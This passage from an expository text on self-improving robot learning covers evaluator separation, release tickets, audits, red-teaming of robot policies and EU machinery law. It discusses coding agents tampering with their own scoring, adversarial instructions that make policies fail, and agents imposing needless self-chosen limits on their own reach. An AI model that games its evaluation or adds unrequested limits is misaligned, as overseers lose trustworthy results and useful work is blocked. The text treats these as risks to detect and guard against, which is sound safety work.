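Zhou and colleagues include the same separation in their definition of a self-improving robot. A checking stage inside the improvement procedure decides which changes to keep. The procedure may revise that stage, but an independent evaluator, which the procedure can't read, train on or modify, judges those revisions. When people add new tasks to the evaluator, they have to retest the earlier versions or keep a fixed set of tasks for comparison, because the old and new scores measure different things.

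A grasping policy can't rewrite its own test, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that grasping more reliably gives it no more access to the training script. The risk comes from the coding agent, which has that access. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), which is about agents that evolve programs, the agent's instructions define success only by the verifier's result and forbid access to the evaluator. Such instructions are useful, but file permissions that block access are better. Yu also tested a program that recalculates each score from the individual episodes and signs the result with the checkpoint's identity. It detected all six kinds of tampering that Yu tried, while the software in use at the time detected none.

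### What three systems automate

Recent systems automate different parts of the path, and none of them settles who may release a policy near people.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) automates the training research with coding agents, which improve policies on eight stations, each with two physical robot arms. People and agents first build the safety limits, the reset routine and the success check together. For a zip-tie task, people record a few minutes of successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the check must be. The agents write the check and revise it after people assess the results. They may study the check's mistakes, but they can't train on the held-out recordings or change how accuracy is calculated. The finished check uses two camera views, so a misleading view from one side doesn't count as a success.

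After this, the agents can call the tools but not edit them. They can still rewrite the training code, run experiments and copy good ideas from one another, with unrestricted internet access and without asking permission for individual commands. People thus keep control of the evaluation, even though agents wrote much of it, and the agents can work unattended. On a pin-insertion task, eight robots reached a near-perfect success rate in about 40 minutes, while one robot needed more than an hour and a half.

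The best policies reached 99 per cent success, but Xiao and colleagues count a run as successful if the policy finishes the task within a fixed number of retries, here eight. A policy with only a 44 per cent chance of success on each try would reach the same figure if the eight tries were independent. They are not independent, because the robot can react to what just went wrong, and Xiao and colleagues want to reward that kind of recovery. A factory may not mind a few failed tries, but each one is another chance of hitting somebody whose hand is near the hole. The gripper's force limit makes failed contacts gentler, but Xiao and colleagues present it as protection for the gripper, the parts and the fixtures.

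*RoboLineage* (2026) covers the work between recording an attempt and training on it. Agents review each recording, decide whether it belongs in the training set and look for gaps in the data. The system uses fixed rules to check the files and freeze the chosen set before training. An operator confirms how the robot's sensors connect to the system, resolves uncertain cases and starts the next training cycle. In a benchmark of 500 recordings, the system's decisions matched those of experts 96.4 per cent of the time. It admitted four (2.1 per cent) of the 194 recordings that the experts had rejected, whereas a model that only watched the videos admitted 16 per cent.

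This would not have kept the elbow movement out of the warehouse policy, because the operator's demonstrations were good grasps and a reviewer looking for good grasps would accept them. After evaluation, another agent in *RoboLineage* decides whether to deploy the policy, hold it, roll it back or collect more data, and the operator can follow that decision on screen. When the robot works near people, the agent's decision should be a recommendation that somebody else has to sign.

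*RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) covers changes to the software around the policy, including task templates, recovery rules and the choice of which skill to use, but not to the policy's weights. A new configuration replaces the old one only if it preserves the safety and evidence requirements, does no worse on designated checks, improves a measure chosen in advance, and has release authorisation. The updater can't weaken this rule or the safety interlocks beneath it. The robot keeps the same configuration throughout a mission, and if a release fails, it returns to the last accepted version.

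This is the clearest separation of powers among the three, but it is mainly a proposal. *RegenHarness* describes a four-legged robot inspecting a real warehouse, but it gives no results for the improvement process and does not specify who grants the authorisation. It also uses one rule for both accepting a candidate and releasing it, so if the safety engineer refuses to authorise a good candidate for crowded aisles, the next revision has to start from the older version. The warehouse would do better to accept the candidate for further development and withhold only its release.

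### Permissions, records and the release ticket

In the warehouse, the coding agent needs permission to edit the training code and read the failure logs. It should not be able to see the hidden test positions or change the scoring program or the scanner's settings. A separate test service runs candidate policies on the fenced robot and signs the results, but can't edit the candidates. Software may accept a candidate that meets the agreed rule. Only the safety engineer can sign a release, and the robots will not load anything without that signature.

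Changes to the acceptance rule need equal care. An engineer whose candidate has just missed a 12-point threshold shouldn't be able to lower it to 10. Someone else should approve any change to the threshold or the hidden tests, then run the current policy through the new version as well. The speed limit in the settings file should have the same access controls as the weights.

Anyone investigating an accident will need to know how the policy was produced. *RoboLineage* records this history, known as provenance, as a graph that links recordings to reviews, training sets, policies, evaluations and deployment decisions. After a complaint about the elbow, an engineer could follow the links from the policy back to the operator's demonstrations and find every other policy trained on them. The engineer wouldn't have to reconstruct earlier decisions from memory, although the records don't show that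 a policy is safe.

The release decision needs a document of its own. For the glossy-box update, the ticket might contain the following:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Digital fingerprints of the weights, controller code and settings file |
| Origin | The version it came from, the frozen training set and the reason for the change |
| Evidence | Signed results for both policies, the number of trials and the measured reach of the elbow |
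| Operating conditions | Aisles 1 to 4 while closed to pickers, boxes up to 10 kilograms, current speed limit |
| Safeguards | Laser scanner with its present stopping distances |
| Authority | Name of the safety engineer, date of signature and date of expiry |
| Way back | The last policy released for the same aisles and the same gripper |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes when the file does. The robots can use it to check that they are loading the version the engineer examined. Yu applies a similar idea to test scores in AgenticRobotics, where a policy's score becomes "stale" as soon as somebody retrains the policy's weights. The software then can't rely on that policy until it has new measurements. Yu has tested this part of the software but not yet used it in a training campaign. A release ticket should lapse in the same way after a change to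 the weights, the settings or the gripper.

The last entry is easy to neglect. If the warehouse has fitted longer grippers since the old policy's release, going back to that policy means running it with grippers nobody has tested it with.

### The price of a strict gate

Strict rules reject good updates. If a new policy is 8 percentage points better than one that succeeds 56.5 per cent of the time, a single comparison with 100 trials of each policy will clear the 1.5w threshold less than 5 per cent of the time. The second test accepts some of the rest but takes more robot time. Small improvements are the most likely to be rejected. Five weekly updates of 3 points each would add up to a large improvement, but 100 trials are too few to detect any one of them.

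A rule that requires a higher score can also reject a safety repair. Suppose the engineers retrain the arm to keep its elbow out of the aisle, and its success rate falls from 97 to 96 per cent. Yu's rule would count this as stagnation. The team should test whether the repaired policy is worse by more than the team can tolerate. With 100 trials of each policy, the formula for w rules out a drop of more than about 7 points, and the team may accept a drop of that size to keep the aisle clear.

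There is also a strong case against accepting every update. In Yu's campaign, the versions that followed the champion scored between 47 and 55 per cent, so a team that always kept the newest version would probably have ended up with a worse one. Wang, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, scored 46.9 per cent on their hardest simulated tasks when it started each one afresh and 42.4 per cent when it reused its own saved routines and notes. It scored 60.6 per cent with routines that another model had saved, so keeping experience was useful, but this model had kept the wrong things.

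Even a quick trial can catch an obvious fault. *VERSE* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent revised the software around another agent. In the run without verification, it submitted a recovery routine that the system rejected in 13 of 50 validation runs. In the other, it tried its draft on a task first, and the version it submitted caused no errors in 50 validation runs. These were software agents, and one pair of runs proves little, but the trial took very little effort compared with the harm a broken recovery routine could cause on a robot.

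If the warehouse decides acceptance and release separately, it can be lenient about acceptance and strict about release. It could provisionally accept small gains, keep every older version, and compare the newest version with the one on the robots every fifth week. A combined gain of 15 points would usually clear the 12-point bar, even though none of the weekly gains could. But the safety engineer would then have to examine five weeks of changes to the arm's path and grip at once. If that is too much to check, the engineers should release smaller changes more often or accept fewer of them.

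Precautions can also pile up without review. Wang, Li and colleagues examined 116 failed or partly failed tests on the real robot. In 87 of them, the policy had stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself, typically after a single incident during practice. One agent had limited its reach to 0.49 metres with the gripper held vertically, although a slight tilt would have extended it to 0.56 metres. An agent can reasonably retest such a limit at a fenced station. The scanner's stopping distance, however, protects the pickers, so only the people responsible for the safety layer should be able to change it.

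## Audits and red-teaming before release

The release ticket for the glossy-box policy lists measurements and safeguards, but somebody still has to check whether they are good enough to protect the pickers. An audit checks the evidence behind a safety claim, and red-teaming looks for dangerous behaviour that the evidence doesn't show. Either can block the release, in which case the robots keep running last week's policy.

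The ticket allowed the policy to run only in aisles closed to pickers. Suppose the operator now wants to use it in aisle 5 while pickers are working there.

### What an auditor checks

An auditor can test a specific claim, such as that in aisle 5, with boxes of up to 10 kilograms, the scanner will stop the arm before it can hit a picker, but "the policy is safe" is too vague to audit. To test the specific claim, the auditor needs the versions and training set named on the release ticket, and recordings of every test, including failures. The engineers also hand over a list of the hazards they considered, the safeguards they rely on and the faults they haven't fixed.

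The auditor first checks that the engineers tested the version they want to release, then looks for a safeguard against each hazard and a test of each safeguard. The scanner is the safeguard against the elbow hitting someone, so one test should have a dummy approach the arm while it is fully extended. If the scanner sits at ankle height, the auditor will also want to know whether it detects someone leaning in from behind a cart. The auditor then repeats some of the tests without telling the engineers in advance which ones.

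At the end of the audit, the auditor lists the unresolved faults in writing and states whether the evidence supports the claim. If it doesn't, the auditor blocks the release until the engineers fix the problem, produce better evidence or make a narrower claim, such as one that covers aisle 5 only at night, when it is empty.

Audits and red-teaming came late to robotics. In *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, Bharadhwaj (2022) urged researchers to work out how to audit learned robot policies for failures and unintended behaviour. The paper gave high-level guidance and explicitly did not attempt a concrete framework.

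In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, a later and more specific proposal, Panasonic researcher Ando separates evidence that a robot can do a task from evidence that it can keep working safely at a particular site as the site and the model change. Ando treats safety, security, governance, update records and awareness of the site's limits as gates, so a robot that fails any one of them isn't ready, however well it grasps objects. Ando also wants researchers to publish each result with a card listing the number of trials, how often people intervened, the fallback mode and the conditions not tested. Teams would write "not measured" where they have no measurement, so that readers don't mistake a gap for a pass.

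This is a proposal, and Ando finds that many robot-learning papers still report success rates, tests on unfamiliar tasks or objects, and videos. *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026) makes a similar complaint about products, pointing out that anyone can buy a $14,000 humanoid that has no reviewed safety certification or standard test protocol. Kolhar tests robots at Figure AI, an American humanoid maker, but wrote the article in a personal capacity.

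### When an update makes old evidence obsolete

A test result applies to the version tested, and the warehouse has a new version every week. Luo and colleagues list the safety assumptions that different kinds of change can break. Their list covers both the policy and world models, which are trained to predict what will happen after an action.

| What the update changes | Assumption that may fail | What to check | Risk that remains |
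|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, or software that estimates the robot's state | Commands stay within the controller's limits, and delays and uncertainty stay as expected | Limits and timing, then monitored trials | Contact the sensors miss, or outdated estimates of uncertainty |
| World model or training data | Predicted contacts and failure rates match reality | Predictions against physical cases kept out of training | Rare damage that a few tests don't reveal |
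| Reward, success judge or selection rule | A high score means intended and safe behaviour | Protected tests, and cases where judges disagree | Incomplete criteria, or sensing errors the judges share |
| Memory, skills, operating software or reset routine | Each skill starts in suitable conditions and ends in a state the robot can recover from | Starting conditions, and recovery as a separate test | Damage that a rollback can't undo |
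| Training or research code | Access limits, separation of tests and budgets still hold | Write permissions, fixed tests and external stops | Harm from permitted experiments, or hazards nobody modelled |

*Source: adapted from Luo and colleagues.*

One change in the first row is easy to overlook. Many policies don't output a speed in metres per second. The network produces a number u on a scale calculated from its training data, and other software converts it into a physical command. In a simple case the conversion is

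v = s × u

where v is the speed and s measures how widely speeds varied in the training data. Suppose the warehouse's software rejects any u above 2. With the old data, s was 0.25 metres a second, so the arm could move at up to 0.5. The new demonstrations came from a remote operator who works faster, and the training software recalculated s as 0.4. The limit in the settings file is still 2, but it now allows 0.8 metres a second.

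If the safety layer takes 0.2 seconds to respond and the arm then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, an arm moving at v metres per second travels 0.2v + v²/4 metres before it stops. That was 16 centimetres at the old top speed and is 32 at the new one. Suppose the scanner triggers the stop when the elbow is moving straight towards a picker 25 centimetres away. At the old top speed, the arm would have stopped about 9 centimetres short of the picker, but at the new one it hits the picker at about half a metre per second.

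An engineer who compares the old and new limits will find no difference, and the grasp success rate may even have risen. The auditor can catch the change by sending the largest permitted command to the fenced robot and measuring how fast the arm moves. A better design would also have the safety layer limit the speed in metres per second, after the conversion. Luo and colleagues discuss the same problem through FAN, a robot-learning method that keeps the numerical meaning of actions fixed across updates.

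A rollback could also cause the accident if the warehouse restores the old weights but leaves the new value of s in place, because the old policy will then move 60 per cent faster than it did in any test. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend restoring compatible components together.

Repeating every test every week would be expensive and often pointless. Luo and colleagues suggest recording which component versions each check covered, so that only the checks that depend on a changed component need repeating. The new value of s means repeating the stopping test, but not an earlier test of whether the scanner can detect a person in dark trousers, since the scanner works independently of the policy. The auditor can keep that result until somebody changes the scanner or its position.

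### How a red team works

The term "red team" comes from the military, where such a team plays the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. In the warehouse, the red team starts with a harm, such as the robot's elbow hitting a picker's head, and then varies the situation. The picker might be tall or crouching, a cart might block the scanner's view, the box might be at the back of the shelf, or a worker might tell the robot to hurry. The team runs many combinations in simulation and tests the most worrying ones on the fenced robot, with a padded dummy in the picker's place.

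When the policy fails a test, the team judges how badly the failure could have hurt someone. The engineers repair the cause, and the team repeats the failed case along with new ones like it. If the repair used new demonstrations that only taught the policy to avoid a dummy in one position, the policy will pass the original case and fail the others.

Red-teaming should cover more than the policy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, criticise current practice for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting how models, users and surroundings affect one another. For example, testing only the dance program of the restaurant robot in Cupertino would not have revealed that the staff had trouble stopping it. Majumdar and colleagues also want teams with a mix of expertise. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) proposes that robots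 take part too, with people and robots challenging each other's assumptions about a shared task.

### New wording and altered scenes

Software can generate test cases faster than people can. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads images and text, to write test instructions for a robot policy. GPT-4o receives a picture of a simulated scene and a short task description, then writes several sets of instructions for the task. The software picks the most varied set and tries it on the policy. Instructions that make the policy fail go back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round.

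In one benchmark, the 3D-Diffuser policy succeeded on 90 per cent of attempts with the standard instructions and 53 per cent with the generated ones. In another, its success rate fell from 79 to 3 per cent, even without repeated rounds. The success rate of OpenVLA, a much larger policy, fell from 76 to 30.8 per cent on picking up a can. One instruction for opening a drawer, "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself," never worked. Wording that made 3D-Diffuser fail often made a different policy fail too, so a red team can reuse its cases on later candidates.

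*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, while changing seven things one at a time: the layout of objects, the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, and noise in the camera image. One model, π0, succeeded in 94.2 per cent of the original tasks, but in 15.8 per cent when the camera was in a different position and 6.6 per cent when the arm started in a different pose.

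Changing the instructions seemed to do less damage, apparently because the models often ignored them. On one group of tasks, a version of OpenVLA did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models often carried out the original task. A warehouse that uses such a policy shouldn't rely on a picker saying "wait" as a safeguard.

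The scores have improved since. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent overall on the altered tasks, and 96.2 per cent when the arm starts in a different pose. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested another recent model without any extra training for the changes. The model succeeded in 96.75 per cent of the original tasks and 80.03 per cent of 10,030 altered ones, which leaves about 2,000 failures. High scores on a public test become less informative as developers work to raise them, so an auditor needs some cases the developers haven't seen.

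### Predicting failures before they happen

The studies of wording and altered scenes ran entirely in simulation. Building an accurate simulator of a new workplace can take months, and testing every change on hardware is slow and sometimes dangerous. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict which changes would cause trouble without setting them up.

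Their system, RoboART, starts with ordinary photographs from the robot's cameras. An image generator edits them, for example to add a person beside the table or turn the light blue. RoboART then measures how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy, by comparing the network's internal representation of it with those of ordinary training images. It flags an image as an anomaly if the difference exceeds a threshold, and predicts the success rate as

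R ≈ 1 − α

where α is the share of images flagged. The threshold comes from normal conditions. Both policies in the study succeeded about 65 per cent of the time, so RoboART set it to flag about 35 per cent of ordinary images. If it flags 90 per cent of the images with a change, it predicts a 10 per cent success rate.

The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real arm, covering twelve changes and two policies. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 trials per condition, chance could account for much of that error. They then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success. Training on these demonstrations multiplied the success rates there by two to seven, and success also rose under lighting and backgrounds that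 the new data didn't include.

RoboART can't find problems that don't show in a camera image, such as a box that is heavier than it looks. It also evaluates only the opening image of each attempt, so in the warehouse it would miss a picker who walks into the aisle halfway through a grasp.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, simulates a robot's whole attempt at a task. The team further trained Veo, Google's video generator, on robot recordings. Veo takes the opening camera images and the movements the policy chooses, and generates what the cameras would see next. The policy chooses its next movements from those images, and the cycle repeats. People watched the eight-second videos and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

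The team checked the simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The simulator ranked eight versions of the policy accurately on familiar tasks, although its predicted success rates were too low. For the best version, the team also altered the scenes and rebuilt them in the laboratory. The simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would affect success least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The videos also showed a reason for some failures. For example, when the policy was told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

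The team used the same simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. It left out requests whose text and image made the danger obvious, since a filter could reject those without running the policy. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, selected scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. "Put it on the counter", for instance, might leave an object too close to an edge or a person. The team then reproduced some of the unsafe behaviours on a real robot. This confirms that those behaviours can happen, but an auditor can't learn from a few examples how often they happen or what the simulator missed.

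### Failed tasks and injured people

Most of the percentages in these studies describe task performance. A robot can fail at a task without endangering anyone, for example by reaching for a banana instead of a brush, and it can also complete a task while putting a person at risk.

In RoboART's trials, raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65 to 10 per cent, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. The second result is good for grasping but means very little for safety, because a policy that does not respond to the person at all would get the same score.

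| Study | What it measured | What happened on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Karnik and colleagues | Task success with new wording, plus examples of objects falling off a table | Nothing, all tests ran in simulation |
| Fei and colleagues | Task success after seven kinds of change | Nothing, all tests ran in simulation |
| Majumdar and colleagues (RoboART) | Predicted task success after twelve changes | More than 500 trials checked the predictions |
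| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | Predicted task success, plus a search for unsafe behaviour | More than 1,600 trials checked predicted success, and the team reproduced examples of unsafe behaviour |

Karnik and colleagues counted behaviour as unsafe if an object fell off the table. In one case the instruction was to rotate a blue object slightly and keep it in place, so a filter for dangerous requests would have let it through. They also warn that someone could deliberately use a harmless-sounding instruction to make a robot hurt people.

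To assess the danger to pickers, the warehouse's red team can use simulation to record the smallest distance between the arm and the person, the arm's speed at that moment, and whether the scanner had already triggered. In tests with the fenced robot, a dummy with force sensors can measure how hard its elbow hits. Video can't show this reliably because a gentle touch and a painful blow may look much the same.

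The team then has to compare the faults it finds. Engineers commonly score each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. Kolhar points out that a catastrophic fault that is rare and easy to detect scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10, the same as a trivial fault that is rare and hard to detect. In the warehouse, a blow to the head could get the same score as a scuffed box. The team should judge severity separately and let a severe enough fault block the release regardless of its total score.

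The team's log should also note whether software predicted each fault, a simulator produced it or a real robot repeated it. The warehouse can weigh this evidence differently depending on what would happen if it were wrong. A credible prediction that the elbow will hit someone is enough to hold the release while the team tests it, but letting pickers into the aisle requires more than a prediction that it won't.

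### Which parts still need a person

Software can write most of the test cases. GPT-4o produced instructions that the people who wrote the benchmarks had not thought of, and RoboART ranked changes in lighting and furniture that would be hard to rank by intuition. Software can also generate hundreds of variations on one scene, such as a box at the back of a shelf, which a person would find tedious.

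People also score attempts partly because that is current practice. People scored the Veo videos, but Karnik and colleagues used a program that read the result from the simulator. A program can measure the distance between an arm and a dummy more accurately than a person watching a screen. Someone should still check a sample of the scores, because the faulty success detector in the *SEAR* experiments marked hundreds of failed grasps as successes, and a faulty contact detector could miss hundreds of collisions.

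Judging whether a test is realistic is harder to automate. One generated instruction told the robot to find a light and "suppress its glow". The robot usually failed, but a picker would be unlikely to phrase a request that way. Recordings of what workers say could resolve many such cases without an expert. For scenes, Majumdar and colleagues used a second model to reject badly edited images, and hardware trials showed how far the remaining images could be trusted. But if nobody has recorded that pickers in aisle 5 step over the carts when they are in a hurry, a model with access only to the logs can't take this into account, so someone has to watch the pickers or ask them.

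People have to decide which harms matter. A model should be used to suggest harms, because it can produce hundreds and its list may include one that the engineers overlooked. But an audit will miss any harm it doesn't measure. Karnik and colleagues counted objects that fell off a table, which was a reasonable start, but an arm that brushed someone's face would have passed that test. The pickers should have a say in the list, since they will be standing in the aisle with the robot.

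An operator cannot decide how much risk to accept through testing alone. The operator might estimate from tests that a robot's elbow will lightly touch a picker once in 5,000 robot-hours, or about once a week across the fleet. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much a touch hurts, whether the pickers have agreed to it, what the operator would have to give up to prevent it, and what the law allows.

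For harms people have already considered, the operator could agree on limits once instead of involving people every week. Software could then apply those limits to each update more consistently than a tired engineer. It would even be safer to let software block a release on its own, for example when a test is out of date. But somebody has to look again when an update causes a new kind of harm or the engineers ask for a higher limit. Luo and colleagues also think human attention is most useful where the automatic evidence is weakest, such as when outcome signals disagree or somebody proposes changing a safety-relevant component.

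### Who can afford to say no

An auditor may find a serious fault in a product the company badly wants to sell. On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California. He claims the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He also alleges that it dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

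*Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports Gruendel's claim that he warned executives the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* adds allegations that a malfunction left a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door and that a safety roadmap shown to prospective investors was weakened after a major funding round.

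According to a news summary by AllMind, Figure rejects Gruendel's account, says it dismissed him for poor performance, and plans to fight the lawsuit. The complaint and the denial don't establish what happened. The case had just begun when the press reported on it in November 2025, and its current status is unclear.

Any robot maker could have trouble finding an auditor who is both well informed and independent. A safety engineer on staff knows the machine, can see every log and can keep up with weekly updates, but depends for a salary on people who may lose money if the release is late. An outside auditor has less to fear from refusing to approve one release, but may see only what the company chooses to show and may want to be hired again.

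The warehouse's own safety engineer could audit each update and report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. An outsider could also pick a few past releases at random every few months, look at the original recordings and check whether the engineer's findings were justified. Formal certification by outside bodies is a separate matter that involves standards and law.

A manager may have good reason to disagree with an auditor, who can be overcautious or wrong. The manager should then have to answer the finding in writing and get a second qualified person to review it, while the robots keep running the old policy. The operator should also keep every version of the safety plan, with the name of whoever changed it and the reason. Then, if somebody removes the padded-dummy test after the first audit, the next auditor can see that the plan used to include it.

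## Safety standards and legal duties when behaviour changes

If a robot injures a warehouse picker after the safety engineer has approved its policy for release, investigators will ask what the law required of each company involved. Passing the operator's internal audit may help a company show that it met its duties, but it is not a defence in itself.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, deals directly with machines whose behaviour changes after sale. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Its requirements depend largely on whether the learned software protects people and whether the maker planned for the change. It does not ban learning or require a government permit for each update, as some places do for driverless cars.

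### Laws, standards, declarations and certificates

The Regulation is binding and lists essential health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into use. Most of these requirements are general. For example, makers must prevent dangerous contact with moving parts, but the Regulation doesn't specify a safe distance or a force limit.

Standards, which technical committees write, supply that kind of detail. The recitals (explanatory notes) in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the signed text of the same law, describe compliance with standards as voluntary. Companies can choose another solution if they can show that it meets the requirements. They still have a strong reason to comply, because once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard as "harmonised", authorities presume that a machine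 built to it meets the requirements that the standard covers.

The maker takes responsibility for a machine's compliance in a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine. For most machines, nobody outside the company has to check the claim. A notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess machines, issues certificates. When the law requires a notified body to take part, its identification number follows the CE mark.

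The warehouse company may have several of the roles in this table at once.

| Role | Main duties in the EU |
|---|---|
| Maker | Assess the risks, meet the safety requirements, sign the declaration, and correct or recall unsafe machines |
| Supplier of an arm that can't yet do a specific job | Meet the relevant requirements and provide assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation |
| Integrator who combines machines into one working system | The maker's duties for the combined system |
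| Employer | Assess workplace risks, provide suitable equipment, and inform and train workers |
| Operator of the robots | Use them as instructed, and take on the maker's duties after a substantial modification |

The employer's duties come from separate EU directives on workplace safety and work equipment, which member states put into national law. These duties apply even when an update is too small to affect the maker's declaration. The engineers who retrain the policy every week therefore can't leave the pickers' safety to the company that built the robot.

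### What the robot standards cover

ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot, including its stopping functions, speed limits and controls. Part 2 covers the installation, so the integrator must consider the gripper, the load, the layout of the aisle and the people who work there.

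The 2025 edition includes guidance on people and robots sharing a space that ISO had previously published separately, gives more detailed requirements for safety functions, and adds cybersecurity. It treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, since an arm that can safely touch a person becomes dangerous when it holds a knife. Some questions about the wheeled bases in the warehouse also fall under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

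ISO 13482 covers robots that provide personal care outside factories. The 2014 edition deals with mobile servants, devices that physically assist a person, and machines that carry people. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more widely. For a household robot, ISO 13482 is a better starting point than ISO 10218 because the people nearby may be children or guests with no training.

Neither standard was written for machines that fall over when their motors lose power. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they balance on legs or wheels. It is in development, with publication planned for about May 2028. Agility expects to offer early access to Digit 5 about a year earlier.

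The European Union already requires machines to be stable enough not to overturn, so makers of balancing robots can't wait for the standard. Machines must also cut the energy supply to their motors after a normal stop. The exception is an operational stop, in which the motors stay powered while the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A humanoid could use this exception, but its maker would still have to show that the stop was safe. If current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the maker has to come as close as possible.

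### Learning under the Machinery Regulation

The Regulation uses the phrase "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" but doesn't define it. The phrase clearly covers a robot that changes its own policy while working, but it may not cover a frozen network that engineers retrain elsewhere and then install. The recitals exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only performs programmed functions. It is unclear whether this exclusion applies to a frozen network, which can't learn while it runs but whose behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming.

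The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise from the machine's intended evolution, as far as the maker can foresee them at the time of sale. The recitals also include foreseen software updates. A maker who advertises weekly retraining must therefore assess the foreseeable hazards of that retraining as well as those of the policy installed at sale.

Self-evolving machines must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct them to keep them safe. The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A robot may therefore learn a new grasp, but it may not shorten its stopping distance because people tolerate it.

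Makers can still do their own assessment of most machines with learned policies. Stricter rules apply when the learning system performs a safety function, meaning a protective function whose failure could increase a risk. For example, detecting a person and stopping the arm is a safety function, while choosing how to grasp a box is ordinarily a task function.

In Annex I, the European Union lists machinery that needs special assessment. Part A includes self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions, whether sold separately or built into a machine, and a notified body must assess them. Part B includes protective devices that detect people. Their makers can assess them without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

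For Part A, the maker can have a notified body examine a representative machine, examine each unit, or approve and monitor the maker's quality system for design, production and testing. The last option probably suits frequent updates best. If the body has approved one version of a person detector, the maker has to go back to it with changes that could affect compliance. A quality system can include a procedure for testing updates, but this doesn't permit the maker to install whatever the training run produces.

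### Records that a robot has to keep

The release ticket described earlier has a legal counterpart in the Regulation's record-keeping requirements.

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Identity of the installed software needed for safe operation | Available at all times |
| Evidence of interventions in the software, or changes to it or its configuration | No period stated |
| Log of interventions and of safety-software versions uploaded after sale | Five years after each upload |
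| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines | One year after collection |
| Technical documentation and declaration of conformity | Ten years after sale or first use |

The five-year rule refers to safety software, so it may not cover every weekly version of the grasping policy. Discarding those versions would still be a mistake. If a picker sues over a lasting injury two years after an accident, the robot's data on its safety decisions may be gone, and the old policy weights may be the only way to reproduce the movement.

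The Regulation also states that the five-year log and the one-year decision data are only for demonstrating compliance when an authority asks for them, so it is unclear how far an injured worker could use them in court. The warehouse should decide in advance which records to preserve after an accident, subject to privacy law.

### When a change makes someone the manufacturer

A company that makes a "substantial modification" takes on a manufacturer's legal duties. The threshold is higher than the name suggests. The change can be physical or digital, but it has to meet all of these conditions:

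- It happens after somebody has sold the machine or put it into service.
- The original maker did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- That hazard or risk requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong.

Whoever makes such a change has to assess the affected machine, prepare the documentation and declare on their "sole responsibility" that it complies. If the change affects only one machine in a larger system, the duties cover only that machine. The exemption for private people who modify a machine for personal use doesn't apply to the warehouse.

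The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who are treated as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance or if they sell it under their own name. A distributor that installs its own policy on robots before delivering them could therefore take on duties that a customer making the same change would not.

The Regulation doesn't specify how detailed a maker's plan must be for a change to count as "foreseen". A maker could describe the permitted training data, the largest reach and speed, and the tests that every new policy has to pass, or it could write only that customers may retrain the robot. The detailed version gives a customer a much better argument that an update was part of the original design, and it gives the maker something definite to examine in its risk assessment.

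The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) covers this more explicitly for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the initial assessment and technical documentation. Although this definition comes from a different law, a robot maker could sensibly determine, assess and document changes in the same way.

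### Human oversight under the AI Act

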